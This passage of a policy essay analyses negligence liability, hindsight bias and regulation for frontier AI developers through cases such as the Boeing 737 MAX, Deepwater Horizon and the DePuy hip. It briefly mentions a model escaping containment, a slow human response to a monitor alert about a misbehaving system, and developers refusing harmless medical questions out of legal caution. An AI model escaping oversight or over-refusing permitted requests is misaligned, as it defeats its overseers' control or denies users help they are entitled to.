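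The same thing happens with the numbers in the table. If courts always demanded high care and made the company pay for all the harm, medium care would cost the company 6 and high care 5. If the company paid only for the harm that high care would have prevented, medium care would cost 2 + (4 − 2) = 4, so the company would choose it. Calfee and Craswell agree that under this narrower rule uncertainty can lead only to too little care.

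Schwartz suspects that courts award full damages when nobody can work out which injuries proper care would have prevented. This would often be impossible to work out for an attack planned with the help of an AI model. The developer might then pay for all the injuries, or for none if the victims couldn't prove causation.

The model also complicates proposals for punitive damages, such as Weil's. A traditional recommendation is to multiply damages by 1/q, to make up for the cases in which the company escapes liability. In the table's last column, q is 20% for medium care, so the multiplier would be 5. But at that multiplier, medium and high care both cost the company 6, and any larger award would make it too careful. A multiplier between about 1.2 and 5 would lead the company to choose medium care. With the demanding courts, it would do so only if damages were below about 86% of the harm. Before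 increasing damages, a court would therefore need to know whether the uncertainty was already making a company too careful or not careful enough.

Nobody knows how an unclear legal standard changes what AI developers do. Schwartz complained in 1998 that there was no evidence on how often courts set the standard wrongly or how companies respond, and that the theory had produced no useful predictions. Researchers have learned more about hindsight bias, which can make courts err in one direction.

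### The same precaution before and after a flood

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. In winter, ice or debris could pile up under the bridge and cause a flood, which would do about $1 million of damage. The city could prevent this by hiring an operator to raise the bridge, which would cost $100,000 a year. By Hand's formula, the city should hire the operator if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

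One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing and decided whether to hire the operator. The others heard the same six witnesses at a trial, after the city had chosen not to hire one and a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told them to consider only the information available when the city made its decision.

At the hearing, 6 of 25 students (24%) wanted to hire the operator. At the trial, 15 of 26 (58%) found the city liable for not hiring one. In a third version, the judge also warned about hindsight and asked the students to imagine how events might have turned out differently. These instructions made almost no difference, and 14 of 25 (56%) found the city liable.

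The experiment was small, so the true gap between the hearing and the trials could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 55 percentage points. The students also didn't deliberate as a jury would, and they received no instruction on the burden of proof. Finally, planning for a flood may be a different task from assigning blame for one.

Later studies support the general effect. *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczen, 2022) reports ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants. People who learned of a harmful outcome thought the harm had been more probable, and were more inclined to call the conduct negligent, than people who learned of a neutral one. Professional training doesn't seem to remove the bias. Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan found it in judges' assessments of negligence, according to Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges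 Biased by Hindsight*.

Replication results are more mixed for the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 experiment, which started this research. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to replicate it, one successful and two failed. This gives reason to doubt that hindsight bias appears in every setting, but the evidence from negligence judgments is more relevant here.

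Some of what looks like bias may be sound reasoning. Wittlin's *Hindsight Evidence* argues that a bad outcome can be evidence of a bad decision. Suppose half of companies take low care and half take high care, with the chances of harm in the table. The low-care companies would then have five out of six accidents, so a jury that didn't know how careful a company had been would be right to become more suspicious after an accident. This argument is weaker in the Duluth case, because the students knew exactly which precaution the city had skipped. It is also weaker for a developer that has kept good records.

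Hindsight bias raises q, which can help when companies take too little care. If it doubled each chance of liability in the table's last column, the company's costs would be 5 at low care, 3.6 at medium and 5.4 at high, so it would move from low care to medium. When companies are already careful enough, the bias encourages wasteful precautions.

In Bigus and Georgiou's (2025) model, auditors who expect judges to be biased will probably work harder than they should, and capping their liability or holding them liable only for gross negligence generally doesn't help. The result may not carry over to AI, but it gives some reason to doubt that a liability shield like the one in Illinois's SB 3444 would prevent excess caution.

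### What to write down before release

Jurors will learn that people died, but a developer can preserve evidence of how the risk looked beforehand. The most useful record would give the estimated probability of each serious harm, the precautions the company considered, what each would cost and achieve, and why the company rejected some of them. It would also include any disagreement among staff.

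In the previous section's example, an estimate of the tests' value made before the release would be better evidence than one made by an expert who already knew about the attack. An outside reviewer's estimate would be better still, since a developer that expects a lawsuit has a reason to understate the tests' value. A reviewer who reports before release is in much the same position as the students at the planning hearing.

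Records can also hurt the company. In the Duluth case, a city commission had written a memo that listed car accidents, boat collisions and flooding as hazards of the bridge and recommended that the city consider a winter operator. After the flood, the memo could easily look like a warning that the city had ignored, even though flooding had been one concern among several. A safety report that lists thirty dangers has a good chance of including the one that happens, so a developer should record how likely it thought each danger was, not just list them.

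A company's lawyers might conclude that staff should put less in writing. That could protect the company in court, but it would make the release more dangerous, because managers are less likely to fix a problem nobody has told them about. It would also leave the company with little evidence to show a jury beyond its employees' recollections.

It isn't clear how much a developer's records would reduce hindsight bias in jurors, even if the records were good. Kamin and Rachlinski didn't test records, and the judge's warning they tested didn't reduce the bias. They note that the techniques that reduced it in other studies made people write down reasons why other outcomes could have happened, or facts supporting those outcomes. A court could ask jurors to do this on the verdict form, using the developer's records.

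### Companies that can't pay, and companies in a race

Calfee and Craswell's basic model assumes that the company knows its chances in court, is indifferent to risk, can pay whatever the court awards, and earns a profit that depends only on its own level of care. The last two assumptions fit frontier developers badly.

If the company faces the demanding courts in the table but can pay only 20 of the 100, low care costs it 2, medium care 2.72 and high care 5.02. It would therefore choose low care, even though the same courts led a rich company to take too much care.

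*Liability for Accidents* (2005), a survey of accident law by the economist Steven Shavell, shows that a well-set negligence rule can keep a company careful even if it couldn't pay for all the harm, because proper care frees it from liability altogether. Under the clear standard in the table, the company takes medium care as long as it can pay more than 20. It would need to be able to pay more than 33 under strict liability, since it would still have to pay for accidents that happened despite its care, and more than 31 with the demanding but uncertain courts. Uncertainty therefore removes most of the clear standard's advantage over strict liability.

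A developer might be too cautious about small lawsuits that it would certainly have to pay for, and so refuse harmless medical questions, while spending too little on containing a model whose escape could do more damage than the company is worth.

Racing a rival makes care more expensive for a company. Suppose taking more than low care lets the rival launch first, which costs the company 9 in lost business. Medium care now costs it 11 and low care 10, so it chooses low care even under the clear standard. Medium care is still the best choice overall, because most of the lost business goes to the rival and is not a loss to society. If the rival had to take the same care, the company would avoid most of the 9 in lost business.

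An unclear standard adds to the pressure on developers to cut testing. The developer most optimistic about juries will cut testing first, and the others will have to follow or fall behind. Courts also compare a company with its industry, so if every developer cut its testing, each would look less unusual. *The T.J. Hooper* limits the defence that a company followed industry practice, but a developer could still hope that a jury would accept it.

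### When to fix the line in advance

Insolvency and races are both reasons to decide beforehand what developers must do. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that a rule fixed in advance costs more to write than a standard left to the courts, but the standard costs more to interpret and apply in each case. A rule is therefore cheaper overall when many similar cases will arise.

Suppose a regulator would have to spend $30 million to work out a good rule for testing models, and the rule would save $2 million in legal advice and litigation on each release. The rule would pay for itself after 15 releases. If models changed so fast that the rule was useless after ten releases, it would be cheaper to let courts decide each case. But this calculation covers only the costs of making and applying the law, and a rule that prevented one catastrophe would be worth far more than $30 million.

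Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how complex the law is. A rule can be detailed, and a court can apply a standard crudely. Compute thresholds miss dangerous models mainly because they rely on one number, not because lawmakers chose that number in advance. A rule that also used capability tests could be more accurate, though it would cost more to write and follow.

Companies may prefer a clear rule even if it is stricter. Baker and Raskolnikov show in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that legal uncertainty makes companies worse off when bigger violations are more likely to lead to enforcement or bring heavier penalties. This might help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic backed Illinois's SB 315 even though it requires yearly audits. A clear rule can still be set at the wrong level, so their support is not evidence that the law requires enough care.

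Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that help decide between regulation in advance and liability afterwards:

- **Knowledge of the risk.** Liability works better if companies know more than the government, because they can choose their own precautions. Developers know their models best, although governments may know more about the people who would misuse them.
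- **Ability to pay.** Regulation works better if the harm could exceed what the company owns, as it could in an AI catastrophe.
- **The chance of escaping a lawsuit.** Regulation also works better if victims can't easily trace the harm or prove its cause. That would often be true of a weapon built with help from several models.
- **Administrative cost.** Liability is usually cheaper, because courts examine a company's care only after harm, whereas regulators normally check compliance whether or not harm occurs, as Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, points out. With so few frontier developers, this saving is small compared with the possible harm.

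For catastrophic risks, the second and third factors are strong enough to justify some regulation in advance. Liability is better suited to smaller, more traceable harms, such as those from bad advice.

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell finds that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using only one, because regulators lack knowledge and liability is too weak where companies can't pay damages or victims don't sue. For frontier AI, a regulator could set minimum precautions against catastrophe, and courts could still hold a developer liable for ignoring dangers that it knew about and the regulator didn't, as long as meeting the minimum was not a complete defence.

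## How have other fields dealt with dangerous conduct that was wrongly accepted?

Regulators in other industries have sometimes accepted things that went on to kill or injure people, so whether meeting a regulator's minimum should protect a company from lawsuits is an old question there. A piece of aircraft software, an oil well and an artificial hip all got past the checks that applied at the time, and investigators and courts then had to work out who had misjudged the danger.

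### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these engines tended to push the aircraft's nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail.

Under US certification rules, a manufacturer rates each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the rating determines how much protection the design needs. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, later examined that rating in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). It reported that Boeing had assumed pilots would quickly recognise the problem,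 counter it with their ordinary controls, and follow a memorised emergency procedure if it continued. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, allowed such assumptions.

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. But it didn't simulate the faults that could set MCAS off, so the pilots never faced the other alarms those faults would cause.

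In both fatal crashes, MCAS responded to a false reading from a sensor that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. The same reading set off the captain's stall warning, which shakes the control column, and alerts about airspeed and altitude. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the crew lost control. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed the following March.

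Boeing had evidence against its assumptions years earlier. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in an internal document, alongside a typical reaction time of about four seconds, but never told the FAA. No rule specifically required it to, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The document can be read as a warning without relying on hindsight, because Boeing had described the failure and its consequence in it before anyone had died.

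Boeing also changed the design after the first assessment. In March 2016, a year before certification, it extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. The NTSB noted that Boeing's pilots assessed the hazard again in a simulator and that the company kept the rating. The reassessment still left out the accompanying alarms. A "major" rating didn't require a backup sensor, so MCAS continued to rely on one sensor at a time.

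Boeing says it told the FAA about the wider operating range many times. But an international panel of regulators found that the company had not updated the certification plans to describe it.

The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing. It initially kept approval of two safety analyses covering MCAS, the aircraft's flight-control software, but delegated that to Boeing too in the last few months before certification. In 2013, Boeing employees had agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact". Another Boeing employee, authorised to act for the FAA, approved the plan.

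Delegation makes sense when the manufacturer knows the aircraft best, but it gives the decision to people whose employer profits from a lenient answer. The Department of Transportation's inspector general (OIG, 2021) found that Boeing's arrangements did not make these employees independent enough. Keeping the work inside the FAA would not have fully solved the problem either, since FAA managers overruled 13 of the agency's own technical experts on another hazard in the same aircraft, damage to the rudder cable from an exploding engine.

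The Boeing crashes killed all 346 people on board. Boeing's losses were in the billions of dollars, according to Levin (2020) in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*. In January 2021 the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. About $1.77 billion of this was for airlines and $500 million was for the victims' families, who could also sue.

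The inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. An unfinished FAA review after the first crash found gaps in what Boeing had disclosed, but no "noncompliances". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure treated two crashes of a compliant aircraft as clear evidence that the regulatory system was broken. Two crashes in five months from the same fault are hard to explain as bad luck.

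Congress changed the rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. If a system can alter the flight path without a pilot's command, the manufacturer must now tell the FAA how it works and how it can fail. The FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before delegating the feature's safety assessment. The act also gives the FAA a say over which of a manufacturer's employees may act on the agency's behalf, and penalises managers who interfere with their work.

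Correcting the process has been slower than correcting the aircraft. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations, according to Shepardson (2021), but the inspector general's online record still lists two as open, including one to update the rule for new versions of old aircraft. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee also reported that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests, which were supposed to recheck the failed assumption about how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure.

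### Deepwater Horizon

The Minerals Management Service, the federal agency that regulated offshore drilling, approved BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico without a detailed environmental review. Its rules did not require the safety test that was decisive in the disaster, and a BP employee, rather than a regulator, declared that test a success.

On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon rig was preparing to seal the well and leave it for later use. Heavy drilling mud was holding down the oil and gas. Before replacing the mud with seawater, the crew had to know whether the cement at the bottom would hold. They ran a negative pressure test, which lowers the pressure in the well to see whether it rises again. If it does, oil or gas may be getting in.

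The readings contradicted each other. Don Vidrine, BP's supervisor on the rig, accepted the test even though, as he later told investigators, the results had looked "squirrely" to him. About an hour after he accepted it, Mark Hafle, a BP engineer in Houston, told him by phone that a test with such readings couldn't count as a success. Their call ended at 9:02 p.m., about 36 minutes before oil and gas rose past the seabed valves meant to seal the well, so Vidrine had time to order a new test. Instead, at 9:14, he told the crew to keep replacing the mud. Hafle did nothing further, and the rig exploded at about 9:49.

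Judge Carl Barbier of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana had to decide whether BP's conduct in the Deepwater Horizon disaster was gross negligence, which would raise the maximum penalty under the Clean Water Act. His *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014) defines gross negligence as an extreme departure from the care the circumstances require, or a failure to take even slight care. On this view, gross negligence differs from ordinary negligence only in degree, while recklessness is a different kind of fault.

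The circumstances therefore mattered a great deal. In an old example Barbier cited, leaving a bag unattended in the street is ordinary neglect if it holds apples and gross negligence if it holds jewels. A deepwater blowout could be enormous, and BP's staff knew this well had been troublesome. They also knew the company had used less cement than it might have and had skipped a check of the cement's quality. Barbier did not think every such decision was necessarily unreasonable by itself, but each should have made BP more careful about the pressure test.

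He also stressed that the test was pass-or-fail, so contradictory readings meant failure. Repeating it would have cost very little compared with a blowout. An earlier appeals court decision had left the meaning of gross negligence unclear, so Barbier also applied the stricter standard of recklessness. He found that both men had been reckless, since they knew facts that would have alerted a reasonable person in their position to the danger.

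He also held, as a separate ground, that a series of merely negligent acts added up to gross negligence. These acts included drilling the last 100 feet with little or no safety margin, skipping the cement check, and using leftover material in the well that interfered with the pressure test. He called those three decisions "profit-driven".

Barbier assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to the rig's owner, Transocean, and 3% to Halliburton, which had supplied the cement. Transocean's crew had also misread the test and responded too slowly to the blowout. Halliburton's conduct over the cement was "egregious" and included destroying computer simulations, but the judge assigned no fault for it because he found that the unstable cement had not caused the blowout. This is a limitation of judging conduct through liability, since even outrageous carelessness goes unpunished if it happens not to cause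 the harm.

The finding of gross negligence raised the maximum penalty from $1,100 to $4,300 for each barrel spilled. JD Supra estimated that BP could owe up to $18 billion. BP asked for changes to the findings or a new trial, but the court denied the request (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2015). The court eventually counted 3.19 million barrels, which made the maximum about $13.7 billion, compared with $3.5 billion for ordinary negligence. BP settled for a civil penalty of $5.5 billion, about $2 billion more than the maximum for ordinary negligence.

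BP escaped punitive damages under maritime law. Judge Barbier thought its employees' conduct deserved them, but binding precedent allowed them only if the recklessness came from company policy or from an official who made policy. He remarked that the oil and gas would presumably have behaved the same way if an executive had misread the test. The Clean Water Act had no such requirement, so the two employees' decision counted against BP under that Act but not under maritime law. An engineer's decision to approve a failed containment test could likewise count against an AI developer under one law but not another.

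Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days. More than 100,000 people and businesses filed claims. BP has put its total costs at about $65 billion, which a smaller company could not have paid.

The government suspended deepwater drilling for several months, which stopped careful operators as well as careless ones. It then required negative pressure tests and had independent engineers certify well designs. It also broke up the Minerals Management Service, which had both collected revenue from drilling and regulated its safety.

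### The hip that resembled older hips

Under a 1976 US law, the highest-risk medical devices normally need premarket approval, in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines evidence that the particular device is safe and effective. A maker can avoid this by showing that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, a cheaper route called 510(k) clearance. Even some high-risk devices could use this route, because the law let old types stay on sale until the FDA demanded evidence for them.

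In 2005, DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, obtained clearance for the ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball in a metal cup, without running a clinical trial. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg later traced the chain of equivalence claims behind the hip through 95 earlier devices, and found that surgeons had stopped using some of the oldest metal-on-metal designs because the implants failed too often.

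This method is weak because small differences compound. If each new device in a chain is 5% riskier than the last, a reviewer might reasonably call each one equivalent to the device before it, but after ten steps the risk has grown by 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63).

The moving surfaces of DePuy's ASR XL artificial hip could shed metal particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. Australia's national registry of joint replacements reported an unusually high failure rate, and DePuy withdrew the hip there in 2009. In August 2010 it recalled the ASR XL and a related hip worldwide. By then about 93,000 people had received one of the two. British registry data showed that about one ASR XL patient in eight needed another operation within five years. Patients endured pain and repeat surgery, and in 2013 DePuy agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle the claims of roughly 8,000 Americans.

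In 2011 the FDA ordered makers of metal-on-metal hip implants to study how patients with the implants were doing. In 2016 it required premarket approval for total hip replacements of this type, 40 years after the law first allowed it to postpone that requirement.

### When approval blocks a lawsuit

The DePuy patients could sue because of a Supreme Court decision about a pacemaker. Federal law bars states from imposing requirements on medical devices that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Device makers had argued that a jury verdict against an accepted design was such a requirement.

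Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed, and she sued its manufacturer in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). The FDA had cleared the device as equivalent to an older one. All nine Supreme Court justices allowed her claim about its design to proceed because the agency had never required that design or reviewed its safety in any depth. The Court noted that reviewers spent an average of about 20 hours on a clearance, compared with 1,200 on a premarket approval.

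*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a catheter that burst during heart surgery on Charles Riegel. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, and its maker could not change the design in any way that affected safety without the agency's permission. The Supreme Court held 8–1 that state law could not require a different design. Patients could still sue a maker for violating the federal requirements if state law imposed a matching duty.

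Outside such special statutes, complying with regulation is normally only evidence of care. *Riegel* illustrates the best reason for an exception. A regulator can consider everyone a device might help, while a jury sees mainly the person it hurt. If every approved product could still be challenged in court, makers might withdraw some that do far more good than harm.

The case against the exception is that a regulator can be wrong and often depends on the maker for its information. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in her dissent that Congress had passed the 1976 law to protect patients and probably did not mean to take away their right to compensation. An approval also reflects what the agency knew when it gave it. If the approval still protects the maker from liability after new dangers appear, the maker has less reason to look for them.

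For AI, these cases suggest that protection from lawsuits should depend on how closely someone independent has examined the particular model. Compliance with California's SB 53 involves no official finding that a model is safe, so it resembles clearance at most and gives a court little reason to block a lawsuit. A thorough official review of one model's safeguards would deserve more weight, but only for the dangers it covered and only while the model stayed the same.

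### What the corrections cost

Holding companies liable even when they complied with regulations gave DePuy's patients some compensation and gives other makers a reason to do more than the regulator requires. But it is slow and depends on the defendant being able to pay. One response is to cap liability and guarantee the payment. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes how US law does this for nuclear accidents, limiting compensation to the insurance available to the industry. The paper points out that the cap does not limit the actual harm.

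Reporting after approval costs much less and can catch dangers that no one thought to test for, but it depends on people reporting the right information. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the aircraft had the same fault, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew how to cut power to the stabiliser. After landing, the captain reported the alerts but not that the crew had cut the power, so the next crew did not know that this had saved the aircraft.

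Someone also has to act on the reports. After that crash, the FAA added guidance to the flight manual and left the MAX in service while Boeing worked on new software. In December 2018, three months before the second crash, the agency's analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix.

A regulator can prevent the same mistake from recurring under another brand name by moving a whole class of products into a stricter category, as the FDA did with surgical mesh for pelvic organ prolapse in 2016. But makers of the safer products also have to pay for new studies, and patients may lose access while they wait. By the Supreme Court's figures, premarket approval takes reviewers 60 times as long as clearance, so a regulator can't demand it for everything.

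Recalls and groundings work fastest, though they also stop harmless uses. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months. A hip recall stops new implants, but those already in patients can be removed only with another operation. An AI recall works only on copies that run on the company's own servers, not on published or stolen weights.

### How much of this carries over to AI

Kierans and colleagues want AI developers to adopt aviation's detailed documentation and outside validation. They argue that these practices made innovation easier by reducing uncertainty about liability. They also report that some researchers think AI companies could adopt the control systems of older industries with minor changes, while others would choose a different tool for each kind of harm. They cite research by Rismani and colleagues, which found that hazard analysis methods from aviation and medical devices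 reveal problems in machine learning systems, but that continuous monitoring is still needed after release.

The Boeing 737 MAX case supports the call for monitoring more than it supports confidence in documentation. Boeing produced a lot of paperwork, but the crucial parts were out of date or scattered among people, none of whom had all the information. Much of the validation was also less independent than it appeared.

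The most useful lesson from the MAX concerns assumptions about the people who are supposed to step in. A safety case for an AI model may assume that staff will stop a misbehaving system as soon as a monitor raises an alert. At OpenAI in September 2026, stopping one took more than two and a half hours. A drill with a single clear alert would miss this weakness, just as Boeing's simulator sessions did. Developers could instead test their staff with several simultaneous, conflicting alerts at an inconvenient hour.

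Aviation's method of learning from crashes is harder to copy. Flight recorders let investigators identify the same fault in both accidents, and engineers could then fix a design that would stay in service for decades. Frontier developers replace their models every few months, and the next model may fail in a way the last one didn't. There are also few serious AI accidents, so developers have to guess at probabilities that aircraft makers can estimate from millions of flights.

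Barbier's reasoning is easier to apply to AI because it doesn't need accident statistics. He relied on a known danger, a warning that reached the people in charge, and a cheap precaution they could have taken in time. A court could look for evidence of the same things in a developer's messages and test logs. But every expert at the trial, including BP's own, agreed that the pressure test had failed. AI experts often disagree about what a result means, as METR and Anthropic did over whether research had sped up enough to cross a threshold. A court is much less likely to find an extreme departure from proper care when competent people would have interpreted the test differently. Developers could reduce this problem by writing down before a test which results will count as failures, and by treating ambiguous results as failures too.

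The hip's history should worry anyone who relies on comparisons between AI models. A developer that argues its model adds little risk because similar ones are already available is making much the same argument as DePuy, and the older model may never have been thoroughly tested. Nobody keeps a record for AI models comparable to the joint registries, which followed the same device in thousands of patients and counted how many needed another operation. A fixed baseline like OpenAI's stops small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed, but it can't replace that kind of record.

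## How have other fields dealt with safe conduct that was wrongly penalised?

Regulators and courts that demand more care after a disaster can demand too much. Economists have measured this most carefully in medicine, where doctors who fear lawsuits may practise "defensive medicine", ordering tests and treatments that do patients little good.

### What doctors do when patients can't sue

*Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) covered every elderly patient treated for serious heart disease under Medicare, the US public insurance programme, in 1984, 1987 and 1990. State laws that directly reduced what doctors could lose in a lawsuit, for instance by capping damages, lowered spending on these patients by 5 to 9% without substantially affecting deaths or complications. *How Liability Law Affects Medical Productivity* (Kessler and McClellan, 2002) found that the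 threat of lawsuits affects diagnosis more than treatment.

In *The Truth About Defensive Medicine*, the law firm Decof objects to applying percentages from one group of heart patients to the whole health system. The firm is hardly neutral, but its objection is fair. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2009 that an aggressive package of liability reforms would save only 0.3% of costs by reducing defensive medicine, according to RevCycleIntelligence.

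Comparing states has another weakness, because a state that limits lawsuits may be changing its health care in other ways too. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, avoided this problem by studying the US military. Active-duty service members couldn't sue over negligent treatment at a military hospital, but their families could, and both groups could sue over treatment at a civilian hospital. When the military closed a base hospital, service members who switched to civilian hospitals gained the right to sue, which their families had always had. If spending then rose more for the service members, it was probably because their doctors now had to worry about lawsuits.

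Frakes and Gruber found "suggestive evidence" that immunity from lawsuits cuts inpatient spending by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Much of the difference seems to come from fewer diagnostic tests, according to an interview about the study, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*.

The true effect could be larger, since a doctor who treats both kinds of patient may treat them all defensively. But service members are also younger and fitter than most patients, so skipping a test is less likely to hurt them. Neither study could detect a benefit as rare as preventing one disaster in ten thousand cases, which is a reason not to use their results to argue against precautions for catastrophic AI risk.

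The studies are a better guide to everyday overcaution. Doctors can easily be too careful because somebody else usually pays for the scans they order. Similarly, an AI developer that tightens a filter reduces its own legal risk, while the harm from blocking harmless questions falls mostly on users.

### Guidelines as a defence

One remedy is to tell doctors in advance how much care is enough. Maine tried this in the 1990s. Doctors in four specialties drew up about 20 guidelines, including one on when an emergency patient could go without a neck X-ray. Doctors who joined the scheme could defend themselves in court by showing they had followed a guideline, while patients' lawyers couldn't use the same guideline against them.

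Doctors rarely used the defence, and the state's Bureau of Insurance found no measurable effect on claims, settlements or insurance premiums. Twenty guidelines cover very little of what doctors do, and a doctor would still have had to convince a court that the patient fitted the guideline.

The scheme probably didn't excuse much dangerous conduct either, since specialists had written the guidelines with patients' safety in mind. Illinois's failed liability shield for AI developers would have been riskier in this respect because each company would have written its own protocol.

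### How vaccine makers left the market

Lawsuits had a much more drastic effect on vaccines. In the early 1980s many American parents came to believe that the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP) had caused their children's seizures and brain damage. Its makers faced nine product liability suits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three US makers withdrew. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales, and when it had production problems in 1984 the country ran short of vaccine. The Supreme Court recounted this history in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011).

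Much of the alarm was probably false. In 2006 the neurologist Samuel Berkovic and colleagues reported genetic tests on 14 patients with brain damage that others had attributed to vaccination. Eleven had mutations in a gene linked to a severe childhood epilepsy. But the vaccine did cause fevers and fever-related seizures, so courts couldn't simply dismiss every claim.

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 moved most vaccine injury claims out of the ordinary courts. A family files a claim against the government, and an official called a special master decides it. If the injury appears in an official table and began soon enough after the vaccination, the law presumes the vaccine caused it unless the government proves otherwise. The family does not have to show that the maker was careless. The awards are funded by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents.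 The Act sets the award for a death at $250,000 and caps payments for pain and suffering at the same amount.

A family that rejects the special master's decision can still sue the maker, but *Bruesewitz* narrowed the grounds for doing so. Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures after a DTP dose in 1992, when she was six months old. The government removed her condition from the table a month before her parents filed their claim, and the claim failed. They then sued the maker, arguing that it should have adopted a safer design. By six votes to two, the Supreme Court held that the Act bars all claims about a vaccine's design, but not claims about manufacturing faults or inadequate warnings.

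Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that this left nobody to make sure that manufacturers improved their designs as science advanced. The majority thought that federal regulators, research programmes and injury monitoring could do that. During the 1990s, manufacturers switched to a DTP vaccine that has fewer side effects but protects children against pertussis for less time. It's hard to know how much the earlier lawsuits contributed to the switch.

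By 2025 the scheme had paid out more than $5 billion. But claims often took years, and Congress had never raised the 1986 limits. In July 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, called the scheme broken and said he would fix it. As Secretary, he has considerable power to do so because he can change the table by regulation, so compensation can become easier or harder to get without any change in the medical evidence.

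A fund can keep manufacturers in the market while compensating few of the people their products injure. COVID-19 vaccines, for example, come under a separate and much less generous scheme. Claimants have a year to file, get no presumption that the product caused their injury unless the government has issued a table of injuries for it, and can't appeal to a court. By mid-2025, more than 13,000 people had filed claims over COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, and only a few dozen had received money.

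### The pause on virus research

The closest parallel to judging AI development in advance is US policy on "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists give a virus or other organism new or stronger abilities. They may do this to learn, for example, whether a flu virus could evolve to spread between people, so that they can prepare a vaccine. But the altered virus might escape.

In October 2014 the U.S. government stopped new funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible by the respiratory route. This applied to any influenza virus, not only the highly dangerous strains (U.S. Government, 2014). Some scientists feared that the definition could include work on seasonal flu vaccines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*.

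Accidents at federal laboratories had prompted the pause. Staff had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu culture with a deadly strain. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out that none of these incidents involved making a potential pandemic virus. The government could reply that the mishandling of anthrax in its own laboratories gave it less reason to trust anyone with a more dangerous pathogen.

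The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, first identified 18 projects that the pause might cover, and the final count was 21, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. The head of a funding agency could exempt a project by finding in writing that it was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security". Ten projects on flu or MERS received exemptions.

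If nearly half of the projects really were urgent, the definition covered a lot of research that the government wanted. The exempted projects could still have been dangerous, because exemptions depended on how much the country needed the work, and the rule didn't expressly require officials to find that the risk was low.

The government expected its review to take 12 months, but it took 38. By then, NIH's director thought the 11 projects without exemptions were "probably obsolete". Unlike the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act, the pause had no expiry date, so the scientists could do little but wait.

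### Four reviews in seven years

In December 2017, NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the agency's pause, and a new review process replaced it. The new definition of research needing review no longer named particular viruses. It covered work that would enhance a pathogen until it was likely to be highly virulent, highly transmissible and capable of uncontrollable spread among people. Surveillance and vaccine production were exempt.

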